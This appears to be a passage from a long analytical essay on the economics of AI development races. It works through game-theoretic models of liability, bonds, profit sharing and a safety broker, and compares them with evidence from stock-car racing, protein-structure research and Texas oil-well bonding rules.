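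Finally, a developer may escape the rule by working or selling elsewhere. The EU counts worldwide turnover, so its fine reaches a company that trains models abroad but sells them in Europe. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Federal action could also weaken both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that suggests several ways to attack such laws.

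A deterrent can reduce risk even if one rival is beyond the reach of the law. In Armstrong and colleagues' baseline race, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, suppose the law forces one company to be completely safe and leaves the other free. The free company knows its rival won't cut corners to overtake it. If it is ahead, it can be completely safe too, and if it is slightly behind, it has to give up only a little safety to win. In a new calculation from their model, the risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 5.2%. The regulated company wins only 28% of races instead of half, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61.

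That changes if the two sides are bitter enemies (enmity of 1). The one-sided law still reduces the risk from 41.7% to 16.7%, but the regulated side's expected payoff falls from 0.29 to 0.13. These figures optimistically assume that the unregulated company knows exactly where its rival stands and cuts no more safety than it must. Even so, they suggest that the problem with a foreign refuge is partly political. A government that sees a rival state's victory as a catastrophe is unlikely to keep a law that makes that victory more likely, unless it can also threaten the rival or bargain with it.

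## Which does more when both are put into the same model?

Tan's model, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, puts a penalty and a share of the prize in the same equations, which makes them easier to compare. Two rivals each have a powerful AI system close to ready, and each decides when to deploy it. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the rivals could also be companies. The game ends when one rival deploys, making it the leader and the other the follower.

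### What leading and following are worth

The prize, V, is the value of a system that works as intended. Deploying costs the leader I. The deployment is safe with probability π, and otherwise each side suffers a loss of D. The follower's share, S, is the fraction of the prize that goes to the side that did not deploy first. The expected values are

leading = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

following = SπV − (1 − π)D.

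Suppose that deploying lowers the leader's payoff by 1, the chance of safety is 0.8, a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 10, and the follower gets none of the prize. If the prize is 3, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6, and the follower's is −0.2 × 10 = −2. Both sides would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get 0, but each still prefers leading to following.

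As the prize grows, it passes three thresholds. Leading becomes better than following at the preemption threshold:

I / [(1 − 2S)π] = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

S counts twice here because a share for the follower lowers the leader's payoff and raises the follower's by the same amount. Leading has a positive expected value only above the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π] = 3 / 0.8 = 3.75.

A planner who added up both sides' payoffs would count the catastrophe twice and wait until the prize reached

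[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π = 5 / 0.8 = 6.25.

Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 3.75, so a prize of 3 falls inside it.

In the full model, the prize fluctuates at random and safety improves with research. After τ years of research at learning rate λ, the chance of a safe deployment is π = 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.32, five years of research make a safe deployment about 80% likely, and a sixth year raises this to about 85%. These details don't affect the thresholds, because Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment with π fixed. This is a limitation, because a side deciding whether to wait another year would want to know how much safer its system would become. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

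### Why the disaster drops out

The loss from a catastrophe, D, affects the survival threshold and the planner's threshold, but not the preemption threshold. Both sides lose 10 in a catastrophe whoever deploys, so the loss cancels when either side compares leading with following. If D rises to 20, the preemption threshold stays at 1.25 while the survival threshold rises to 6.25, and the suicide region doubles in width. Greater danger therefore adds to the cases in which a side races although it expects to lose, without slowing the race.

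An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this reasoning to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. A different kind of model also provides some support for the suicide region. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are few of them, but above a critical number of firms they race even though its expected value for them is negative.

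Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace. Peace is worth 0, so a side should strike only if striking has a positive expected value. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking is 3.75, and it rises with D. Tan attributes the difference to the lack of a credible second strike in the AI race, but the algebra depends more generally on what each side expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's race, waiting means that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

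Suppose instead that if one side waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. With no share for the follower, leading is better than waiting when the prize is above

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π.

The table gives this threshold for two sizes of disaster. The formula and figures are a new extension of Tan's model.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this side waits | Disaster costs each side 10 | Disaster costs each side 20 |
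|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The cancellation is complete only in the first row. Once a side thinks its rival might also hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. Danger can restrain rivals in other models too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a pause serves each state's own interest if losing control would be bad enough.

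### Would a warning disaster change anything?

Tan doubts the common expectation that a serious but survivable AI accident would frighten governments and companies into cooperating. Such an accident might convince both sides that D is 20 instead of 10, but that wouldn't change the preemption threshold, which doesn't contain D. Tan thinks the accident would matter only if it was severe enough to make governments introduce liability or profit sharing.

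People could also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they thought. If both sides lowered π from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2. That is a small change for such alarming news, and it happens only because a system is worth less when it is less likely to work.

An accident would have more effect if it changed what each side expected of the other. In the table, the threshold doubles when a side goes from being certain that its rival will deploy to thinking the chance is even, and it triples if the accident also doubles D. Tan's pessimism is therefore justified when an accident changes only private estimates of the danger, but it is less convincing when the accident is so public that each side sees the other's alarm.

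### Two slips in the algebra

The paper makes two mistakes about the suicide region, though neither affects the main argument. Tan says the region exists when D > [πV(1 − 2S) − I] / (1 − π). That cannot be right, because this condition depends on the current prize, V, while the two thresholds do not. At a prize of 20, D would have to be above 75, which implies that the example has no suicide region. When S is 0, Tan's condition holds exactly when a given prize is below the survival threshold.

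Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the right condition:

(1 − π)D > SI / (1 − 2S).

In the example, the left side is 2. The right side is 0 when the follower gets nothing, 0.33 when it gets 20%, and 2 when it gets 40%, so the region exists only while the follower's share is below 40%.

Tan's third proposition also has a sign error. Tan defines the size of the region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold and states that this increases with D, but that difference is negative and falls as D rises. The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which in the example grows by 0.25 for each unit of D.

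### How much of each remedy does it take?

At the planner's threshold of 6.25, leading is worth 0.8 × 6.25 − 1 = 4 more than following. A remedy has to remove that advantage to make the rivals wait as long as the planner would.

Tan's penalty is a private liability, P, which only the leader pays. In the formula, the leader pays it only if a catastrophe follows, so the preemption threshold becomes

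[I + (1 − π)P] / [(1 − 2S)π].

With no share for the follower, the threshold reaches 6.25 when P is 20, or twice D. Ordinary liability would charge the leader only for its rival's loss of 10, which would raise the threshold to 3.75. The leader has to pay twice that loss because its own loss is no longer part of the comparison and so no longer deters it.

The follower's share that has the same effect is

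S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D] = 2 / 5, or 40%.

At this share, the preemption, survival and planner's thresholds are all 6.25, which closes the suicide region. Under liability, the region stays open if the leader counts the penalty among its possible losses. Its survival threshold then rises to 8.75, and between 6.25 and 8.75 it would still deploy at an expected loss to itself.

Tan's treatment of liability has a more important problem. In the text, the developer forfeits its bond for any uncertified deployment, but the formula multiplies the penalty by 1 − π, the chance of catastrophe. If forfeiture is certain, a bond of 4 raises the threshold to 6.25, so a bond of 20 is five times larger than necessary. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the formula would overstate the required bond a hundredfold.

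This correction makes the penalty look more practical. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and suggests the rule mainly as a guide for severe but survivable disasters. A bond of 2(1 − π)D is still enormous for the worst disasters, but it gets smaller as the danger falls.

The next table compares the remedies, including a levy that gives part of the leader's prize to the public. The figures for the levy, the certain bond and the combination, and all those in the last two columns, are new calculations from Tan's equations.

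| Remedy | Size that raises the threshold to 6.25 | Leader's expected payment at a prize of 6.25 | Threshold with half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, paid only after a catastrophe | 20 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Bond, forfeited for any uncertified deployment | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Levy paid to the public | 80% of the prize | 4 | 2.08 |
| Share paid to the rival | 40% of the prize | 2 | 2.08 |
| Share and liability together | 20% and 10 | 3 | 3.13 |

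The liability, the bond and the levy each have to take an expected 4 from the leader. If the leader pays the rival instead, 2 is enough, because the payment also makes following better by 2. For the same reason, the levy has to be 80%, while a share for the rival can be 40%. A windfall clause that pays good causes works like the levy unless the rival values those causes.

Penalties do better in the last column. Half the liability raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75, halfway to 6.25, while half the share raises it only to 2.08, a sixth of the way. Doubts about payment have the same effect as halving the amount. If both sides think there is only an even chance that the leader will honour a 40% share, it works like a 20% share and the threshold falls to 2.08. With a bond that has an even chance of forfeiture, the threshold is 3.75.

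The two remedies also reinforce each other. A 20% share alone raises the threshold by 0.83 and a liability of 10 alone raises it by 2.5, but together they raise it by 5. With sharing, each extra unit of the prize adds less to the benefit of leading, so the prize must be larger before it outweighs the penalty.

### Why very large disasters favour sharing

The required penalty grows with the size of the disaster, but the required share never exceeds one half. If each side lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the planner's threshold would be about 501. Reaching it would take a liability of 2,000 or a certain bond of 400, hundreds of times the cost of deploying. The follower's share would only have to rise from 40% to 49.9%.

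Tan also argues that a penalty leaves the winner-takes-all prize intact, so a leader might regard the forfeited money as a fair price for dominance. At a prize of 100, leading is worth 79 more than following. A liability of 20 reduces this gap to 75, and a 40% share reduces it to 15. The difference hardly matters in the original example, since the planner would also deploy at that prize. With a disaster of 1,000, the planner would not deploy, and Tan's argument is strong.

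However, the share has to be almost exactly right in such a case. Promising 49% instead of 49.9% would raise the threshold only to 62.5, rather than 501. Promising exactly half would remove any reason to lead, since the leader alone pays the cost of deploying. Tan doesn't mind setting the share too high, because the harm from delay is finite and extinction is permanent. But this reasoning holds only if the public can wait for the benefits of AI and a leader can be persuaded to give its rival nearly half of everything.

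### What if the numbers are wrong?

A regulator would have to set these remedies without knowing the true chance of safety, the cost of deploying or what the rivals believe. The table therefore keeps each remedy at the size that suits the original example and changes one fact at a time. The entries, all newly calculated, are the prizes at which rivals deploy.

| Rule | Original example | Chance of safety is 50% | Deploying costs 0.1 | Each side thinks its rival is 5 points less safe | Each side thinks its rival is 10 points less safe |
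|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's threshold | 6.25 | 22.00 | 5.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| No remedy | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Liability of 20 | 6.25 | 22.00 | 5.13 | 5.63 | 5.00 |
| Certain bond of 4 | 6.25 | 10.00 | 5.13 | 5.63 | 5.00 |
| 80% levy | 6.25 | 10.00 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 0 |
| 40% share for the rival | 6.25 | 10.00 | 0.63 | 2.78 | 0 |
| 20% share and liability of 10 | 6.25 | 20.00 | 4.38 | 5.10 | 4.00 |

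Liability adjusts by itself when the danger changes, because a developer with a less safe system is more likely to pay. The other remedies need someone to reset them. Tan argues that windfall clauses, for example, would need a different share for each level of risk.

The third column shows a weakness of sharing. A 40% share raises the threshold by multiplying the cost of deploying, I, by five, so it has little effect if that cost is small. Tan describes I as a sunk investment, but money that a developer has already spent building its system shouldn't affect its decision to deploy. The remaining cost might be only that of running the finished system, and then a share of much less than half would hardly delay anyone. A liability of twice D gives the planner's threshold however much deployment costs.

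The last two columns add Tan's saviour premium, which equals

D × (π_self − π_rival),

where each π is the chance of safety that a side assigns to its own system or its rival's. If each side puts its own at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the premium is 0.5. With no remedy, the threshold falls to 0.63. At a difference of 10 points it falls to 0, so each side would deploy for any prize at all. A warning disaster makes this worse: if D rises to 20, a difference of 5 points is enough.

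The 40% share offers little protection because only the deployment cost of 1 makes following attractive, and a premium of 0.5 cancels half of it. Under liability, the same premium has to outweigh both that cost and an expected penalty of 4. This is a strong argument for combining any promise to share with some penalty, even a modest one. The combination holds up nearly as well as full liability throughout the table.

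Liability does well here partly because the table assumes the leader can pay. If its assets are only 5, the threshold falls to 2.50. A bond with certain forfeiture avoids this problem but does not adjust to the danger.

The bond also differs from the other remedies because a developer can avoid losing it by getting a certificate. If inspectors certify only systems that are 99% likely to be safe, a certified developer would deploy at a prize of about 1.01, compared with 1.21 for the planner. Very little of the original problem then remains, so the bond's main purpose is to make developers seek the certificate.

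### Watching the rival

Tan expects reliable monitoring of chips and safety tests to calm the early part of a race. A leader that can see its rival is years from deploying doesn't need to preempt it, so it can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right, at a prize of 3.75 instead of 1.25. That is still earlier than the planner would choose, because the leader ignores its rival's losses.

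Near the end of the race, monitoring could encourage dangerous development. A follower that sees its rival about to win may launch an unfinished system to avoid losing everything. Tan calls this breakout instability and recommends combining monitoring with a share of the prize, so that the follower would lose less if its rival won.

In Tan's model, the follower can do nothing once the other side deploys. Monitoring becomes more powerful if rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk comes from pushing the most advanced technology further. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would rather stop than continue, as long as its rival stops too.

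If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will stop too. Tan's model rules out this reasoning. But if the firms learn of a stop too slowly, they can race forever, and disaster becomes certain.

Trust matters as well as speed. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, adds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems until release. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, so inspectors would need to see the systems laboratories use internally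 as well as those they sell.

### When losses differ, or restraint lowers the danger

The cancellation also requires both sides to lose the same amount. Suppose the leader would lose 10 in a catastrophe but the follower only 5, perhaps because the damage would be worst in the country where the system ran. The difference works like a penalty on leading and raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 2.50. If the leader could protect itself and lose only 5 while the follower lost 10, the threshold would fall to 0. Tan acknowledges that exposure may vary and leaves this for later research.

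Tan also assumes that one side cannot make the world safer by holding back, because its rival will run the same risk instead. In Gan's model of three laboratories, slowing down does reduce the total danger, but each laboratory still races too fast because it wants to win the prize and counts only a third of the danger it adds.

Gan calculates the effect of removing each cause separately. An ideal sharing scheme would stop the prize from depending on who finishes first. An ideal penalty would make each laboratory count the harm its research could do to the others. The table shows the results for two versions of the race, with a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing carries more risk than the pace that suits all three laboratories, and the last two columns give the fraction of that extra risk that each change removes.

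| Change | Risk of catastrophe in the 75% race | Gap closed in the 75% race | Gap closed in the 25% race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 12% | 91% | 69% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 61% | 80% |
| Both | 6% | 100% | 100% |

Sharing does more in the very dangerous race, and the penalty does more in the less dangerous one. In the less dangerous race, more of the laboratories' haste comes from wanting their ordinary profits sooner, and sharing the prize doesn't reduce that part of it.

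The separate effects add up to more than 100% because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Removing either cause therefore weakens the other, so sharing the prize can still do a lot even if laboratories continue to undercount the danger. Both remedies are idealized, though, and even the penalty covers only harm to other laboratories. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the change in the remedies' ranking between the two races is more informative than the percentages.

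### A broker instead of a regulator

All of Tan's remedies need an authority that can force developers to pay, and no such authority exists above rival states. In June 2026 Kapelko proposed a voluntary alternative: a broker that arranges cooperation between laboratories and spends its fees on safety research. The laboratories might share computing power, data or discoveries that don't compete directly. They rarely do this on their own because it takes a lot of work to find a good match, agree on who owns the results and check that both sides comply. A laboratory would use the broker as long as the fee was less than the gain from cooperating and less than the cost of arranging the deal without help.

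Cooperation brings forward both the prize and the possible catastrophe, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra damage cooperation is expected to cause. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Suppose the follower's share is 20%, which puts the preemption threshold at 2.08, and two laboratories each have a system worth 2. A deal raises the value of each system by 5% to 2.1, which is above the threshold, for a total gain of 0.2. If values grow by about 50% a year, the deal brings deployment forward by a tenth of a year. Safety improves by about 6.4 percentage points a year, so deploying earlier adds 0.64 points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the two sides 20. The fee is therefore about 0.13, which leaves the laboratories with a net gain of about 0.07.

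Kapelko's expectation that laboratories will find the fee easily worth paying is doubtful. If the disaster is twice as costly, the fee rises to 0.26, which is more than the deal is worth, so the laboratories would stay away and the safety fund would receive nothing. A bigger deal doesn't help, because the fee grows in proportion to the gain. The broker therefore has the most trouble attracting laboratories when a catastrophe would be worst. A lower fee would bring them back, but it would no longer cover the danger that their cooperation adds.

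Laboratories that met through the broker could make their next deal without it. Kapelko would exclude those that did from future deals, a threat that should work well in a small industry where everyone expects to meet again. It would have less effect on governments. Kapelko concedes that national programmes could ignore the broker, and that export controls already make cooperation between American and Chinese programmes very unlikely.

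If enough laboratories do take part, safety research gradually closes the suicide region. With a follower's share of 20%, the region disappears when the chance of a safe deployment reaches 96.7%. By then, the survival threshold has fallen from 4.69 to 1.72 and the preemption threshold from 2.08 to 1.72. The broker tries to make developers' systems safer before they deploy, whereas a bond or a share makes developers wait for a larger prize. In a pure winner-takes-all race, where the follower gets nothing, the region would close completely only if deployment were perfectly safe.

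When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the region by only about 29%, because the early years of learning contribute little. Kapelko therefore stresses that the broker would have to start well before the leading system was valuable enough to deploy.

The plan fails if too much of the research also makes AI more capable. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might reveal a dangerous goal but might also show engineers how to build a stronger system. Kapelko describes the overlap with a number, ρ, from 0 for research that helps only safety to 1 for research that helps only capabilities. The broker can succeed only if ρ is below

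A / (A + B).

A is larger when money buys a lot of safety and deployment is still far off. B is larger when more safety remains to be achieved and the overlap speeds up capabilities a lot. If A is three times B, the broker can tolerate an overlap of up to 75%. As deployment approaches and A shrinks to the size of B, that limit falls to 50%.

Above the limit, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work, because the extra money speeds up the race too much. In a stricter version of the calculation, which allows for the slow early years of safety research, any overlap eventually makes further growth harmful. Kapelko would therefore pay only for projects whose results correlate little with general capability, and would publish the measurements so that laboratories could check them. Kapelko admits, though, that researchers have no agreed way to judge this for interpretability.

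## What do other races and industries show?

Nobody can run the AI race twice to compare a profit share with a bond, but economists have measured how people behave in other contests when the prizes change, and how companies behave when a law makes them guarantee in advance that any damage will be paid for. The most useful studies come from motor racing, biology and oil drilling.

### Prize gaps and crashes

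Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, tested tournament theory on American stock-car racing, where the prize gap varies from race to race and a reckless driver endangers everyone on the track. Their data cover 44 regular drivers and 28 of the 29 races on the 1990 NASCAR circuit. They measured the prize gap as the average winnings of the top 20 finishers minus the average winnings of everyone below them. The gap averaged about $11,400 and ranged from roughly $8,000 to $22,000.

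Drivers performed better when the gap was wider, but almost all of the improvement came at gaps below the average. Becker and Huselid measure performance by multiplying a driver's finishing position by an adjustment for the speed of the race. Drivers cannot all finish higher at once, so most of the effect must come from faster races, and the richest races may have been held on faster tracks. Becker and Huselid allow for track length, but that is only part of what makes a track fast. In a smaller sample of 24 teams from another series, each extra $1,000 in the gap was associated with about 1.9 more miles per hour.

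Becker and Huselid measured safety by counting caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while officials clear debris from the track. The average race had just under 40. Across the full range of prizes, the prize gap was unrelated to the number of caution laps. They then let the relationship change at a gap of about $14,200. Each extra $1,000 went with 5.5 fewer caution laps below that point and 4.5 more above it. On these estimates, widening the gap from $8,300 to $14,200 removes about 32 caution laps, and widening it again to $22,000 adds about 35, which makes the race no safer than it was at $8,300.

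The fall at ordinary gaps is the opposite of what a simple theory of racing predicts. It probably happens because a driver who crashes loses the chance of a prize, so a bigger prize gives drivers more reason to avoid crashing. The rise at the largest gaps is closer to the worry about AI, but it depends on three races at most, since every other race had a gap between $8,000 and $13,000. It also becomes much weaker when Becker and Huselid add Daytona, the richest race, which they left out of their main analysis. They ask readers to interpret the safety results very cautiously.

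If the result is real, narrowing an enormous prize gap could prevent accidents with little loss of speed, while narrowing a moderate one might prevent none. But the drivers were also responding to penalties. Officials can remove an aggressive driver from the race or order a stop in the pits, and nobody knows how the drivers would have behaved without those rules.

Other tests of tournament theory have given mixed results. Lynch (2005) describes one analysis in which professional golfers scored better when there was more prize money, and another that used the same method on different data and found no relationship. Lynch also describes laboratory experiments with economics students. In contests between equals, the students tried about as hard as the theory predicts, but in uneven contests the weaker players tried harder than predicted. This is discouraging for AI because, in Armstrong and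 colleagues' model, the leader can be careful only if a distant rival accepts that it is beaten.

### How much does a beaten laboratory lose?

Science is closer to AI development than motor racing is, and scientists often describe it as winner-takes-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured what the losers get in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had independently finished the structure of the same protein before either could see the other's result. They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

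When a rival "scooped" a team, or beat it to publication, the losing team received 21% fewer citations than the winner, which still gave it 44% of the pair's citations. The scooped team was only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Being scooped also reduced citations to later work by 20%, and by 34% for scientists early in their careers.

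Reputation also affected who got credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one took only 46%, less than the loser. A large AI company with many customers might also lose less by coming second than a start-up would.

Winners came from top universities slightly more often, so these races were not perfect experiments. Hill and Stein adjust for such differences and find that winners' and losers' work was nearly equal in quality. A more important limit is that the losers in the main sample had already finished their projects. Teams that learned of a rival's success before finishing took 1.4 years longer to complete their projects and often had to add new material to make them worth publishing.

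Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how many fewer citations they expected the loser of a race to get. The last row of the table shows the expected and actual citation losses as the loser's share.

| | What scientists expected | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, once a paper is submitted | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
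| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |
| Loser's share of the pair's citations | 29% | 44% |

Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". A promise to share the gains from AI could likewise fail, even if it were generous and reliable, because competitors underestimated it. In Tan's original example, a planner would wait to deploy until the prize reached 6.25. Rivals who expected a follower's share of 44% would wait until it reached about 10, but if they expected 29%, they would deploy at about 3.

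Correcting such a mistake takes very little effort, and Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease scientists' fears. Some journals have gone further and promised to consider a scooped paper for a fixed period after the winner publishes. This is a small existing example of compensating the loser, although Hill and Stein do not measure whether it makes scientists more careful.

### Do scientists rush when there is more to win?

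A companion article, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines how competition affects the quality of the work. They predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only facts available before work on it began. Promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones (at the 10th). Scientists also finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of accuracy, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

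Hill and Stein check in several ways whether quality falls because promising proteins are harder to work out. The check most relevant to AI is a comparison with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so being first matters much less to them. Unlike other teams, which spent less time on promising proteins, they spent slightly more, and their quality fell much less. The comparison suggests that competition accounts for a quality loss of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate.

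This is the closest these studies come to testing what happens when the prize gap shrinks, and it supports the case for sharing. But besides having different rewards, the publicly funded groups had a different mission and larger teams than ordinary laboratories, and scientists who disliked racing may have chosen to work there. Rewarding a competitive laboratory for second place might therefore not make it behave like one of these groups.

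Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that randomly gave scientists different versions of an imaginary project. Structural biologists who read that a rival was probably working on the same problem said they would finish in 11 months. Those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. Yet the first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, though it was 5% to 10% lower for the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers found broadly similar effects in other fields.

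The scientists expected to save a lot of time while skipping only a few checks. Some of that time may come from working longer hours or dropping other projects, which would be harmless. But people answering a survey may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, and the quality of the real structures fell substantially.

Together, the database and the experiment are good evidence that fear of losing makes people hurry and do worse work. They are weaker evidence that compensation would calm that fear, because neither varied what the loser received. In the database, the promising proteins offered more to the winner and also attracted more rivals, and the experiment varied only the chance that a rival existed.

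### Oil drillers who had to post bonds

The best evidence on up-front guarantees comes from Texas. Oil and gas companies there must seal their wells with cement when production ends, because unsealed wells can pollute groundwater. Many small companies instead went out of business and left the wells to the state. Fines did little to stop them. Boomhower (2015) reports in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* that in 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas companies, usually because the offender no longer existed.

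A 2001 law required every producer to provide a bond. Before then, a company with a clean record could pay a fee of $100 a year instead. The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with more than a hundred. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, on a date that depended on when it had first applied, perhaps decades earlier. The order was therefore almost as good as random, which let Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, separate the effect of the bond from changes in the oil price.

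The table shows the percentage of producers active before 1997 that left the industry each year. The figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
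| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule immediately drove out about 6% of producers, and those that left tended to have worse environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of companies, those that stayed cut production by 4% to 5%. The largest companies did not change their output. Most of the lost production moved to bigger companies with better records.

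Environmental harm also fell. Departing companies had been leaving the state about 16 unsealed wells a month, and this dropped to about 3. Violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%. These figures compare the years before and after the law, so they are less secure than the results on which companies left. However, the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that violations of water rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones, as one would expect if the bond caused the drop.

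About 97% of the companies with bonds had bought them from an insurer rather than depositing their own money. The insurer promised to pay the state and could then try to recover the money from the company. A safe driller paid between 1% and 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while a risky one might pay more than 10% and also have to offer collateral. On a $25,000 bond, a driller would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. Texas is therefore better evidence of the effect of making companies find an insurer willing to back them than of the effect of holding their money.

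This may explain why such modest bonds worked. The formula required about $6,600 for a well of average depth. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of sealing a well at between $20,000 and $180,000, so the bond would cover at most a third of the cost. Even so, the Texas rule kept out some of the companies most likely to fail.

An AI developer's bond would have to offset a much larger gain from cutting corners. A driller saves thousands of dollars by abandoning a well, while the shortcut in the earlier example was worth $50 billion. Texas drillers also were not racing each other. They sold the same product at a world price, so a company that took an extra month to make a well safe did not lose the market to its neighbour.

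The rule had no measurable effect on the largest producers, but the leading AI developers, despite their size, may be more like the small ones. A laboratory worth $500 billion could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster, just as a small driller could not pay for the worst damage it might cause. The driller, however, could find an insurer to cover its bond, and the laboratory could not.

### Handing the risk to someone else

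Even with bonds in place, oil companies have found ways to avoid paying for cleanup. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies often sell low-revenue wells, and that the buyers tend to be companies with lower revenues. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to seal them. The data cover four states, including Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026).

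An AI company could do something similar by leaving its most dangerous experiments to a small subsidiary or an outside contractor. A bond that depended on the developer's size would then be too small for the risk. Attaching the bond to the system would be safer, because anyone who trained or deployed it would have to provide the same guarantee.

Regulators can also become reluctant to enforce a rule when doing so might push a struggling company into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes. One of its examples, Diversified Energy, had a market value of $1.14 billion, but sealing its wells, about 68,000 in all, would have cost $1.36 billion even at the lowest typical cost of $20,000 each.

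Governments might similarly hesitate to impose a ruinous fine on an AI company that their hospitals and armed forces relied on. A bond posted in advance would make enforcement easier, but a Texas-style guarantee would help less if the insurer could then demand repayment from the developer.

### Mistakes that people can repair

Biologists can correct a careless protein structure. Hill and Stein find that later work eventually recovers most of the lost quality, and that repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000. They estimate that racing has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. That is wasteful, but science can absorb it. If an AI disaster were permanent, no later team could correct it, so a loss of care that biologists barely notice could be unacceptable.

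People also learn how dangerous their behaviour is by repeating it. NASCAR drivers raced 29 times in 1990 and saw the results of recklessness almost every week. Texas had about 5,300 oil and gas producers in 2001. If each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, insurers would see about 53 accidents annually and could soon work out which companies to charge more. If five leading AI laboratories each had the same risk, insurers would expect one accident every 20 years. They could still inspect a laboratory's safety tests, but they would have almost no record of disasters to compare the results with.

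The harm in these industries also fell unevenly, whereas in Tan's model both sides suffer equally whoever deploys first. A driver who slowed down could avoid some crashes, and a laboratory that took its time did not suffer if its rival published a poor structure. Texas drillers did not have to decide whether to cut corners while believing that a competitor was about to poison the same water anyway.

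## What can rival states offer each other, or threaten?

The commitment problem is worse between states than between companies. A court might make a company keep a promise to share its gains, but nobody could enforce a treaty against a country that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

### Why the leader would stop paying

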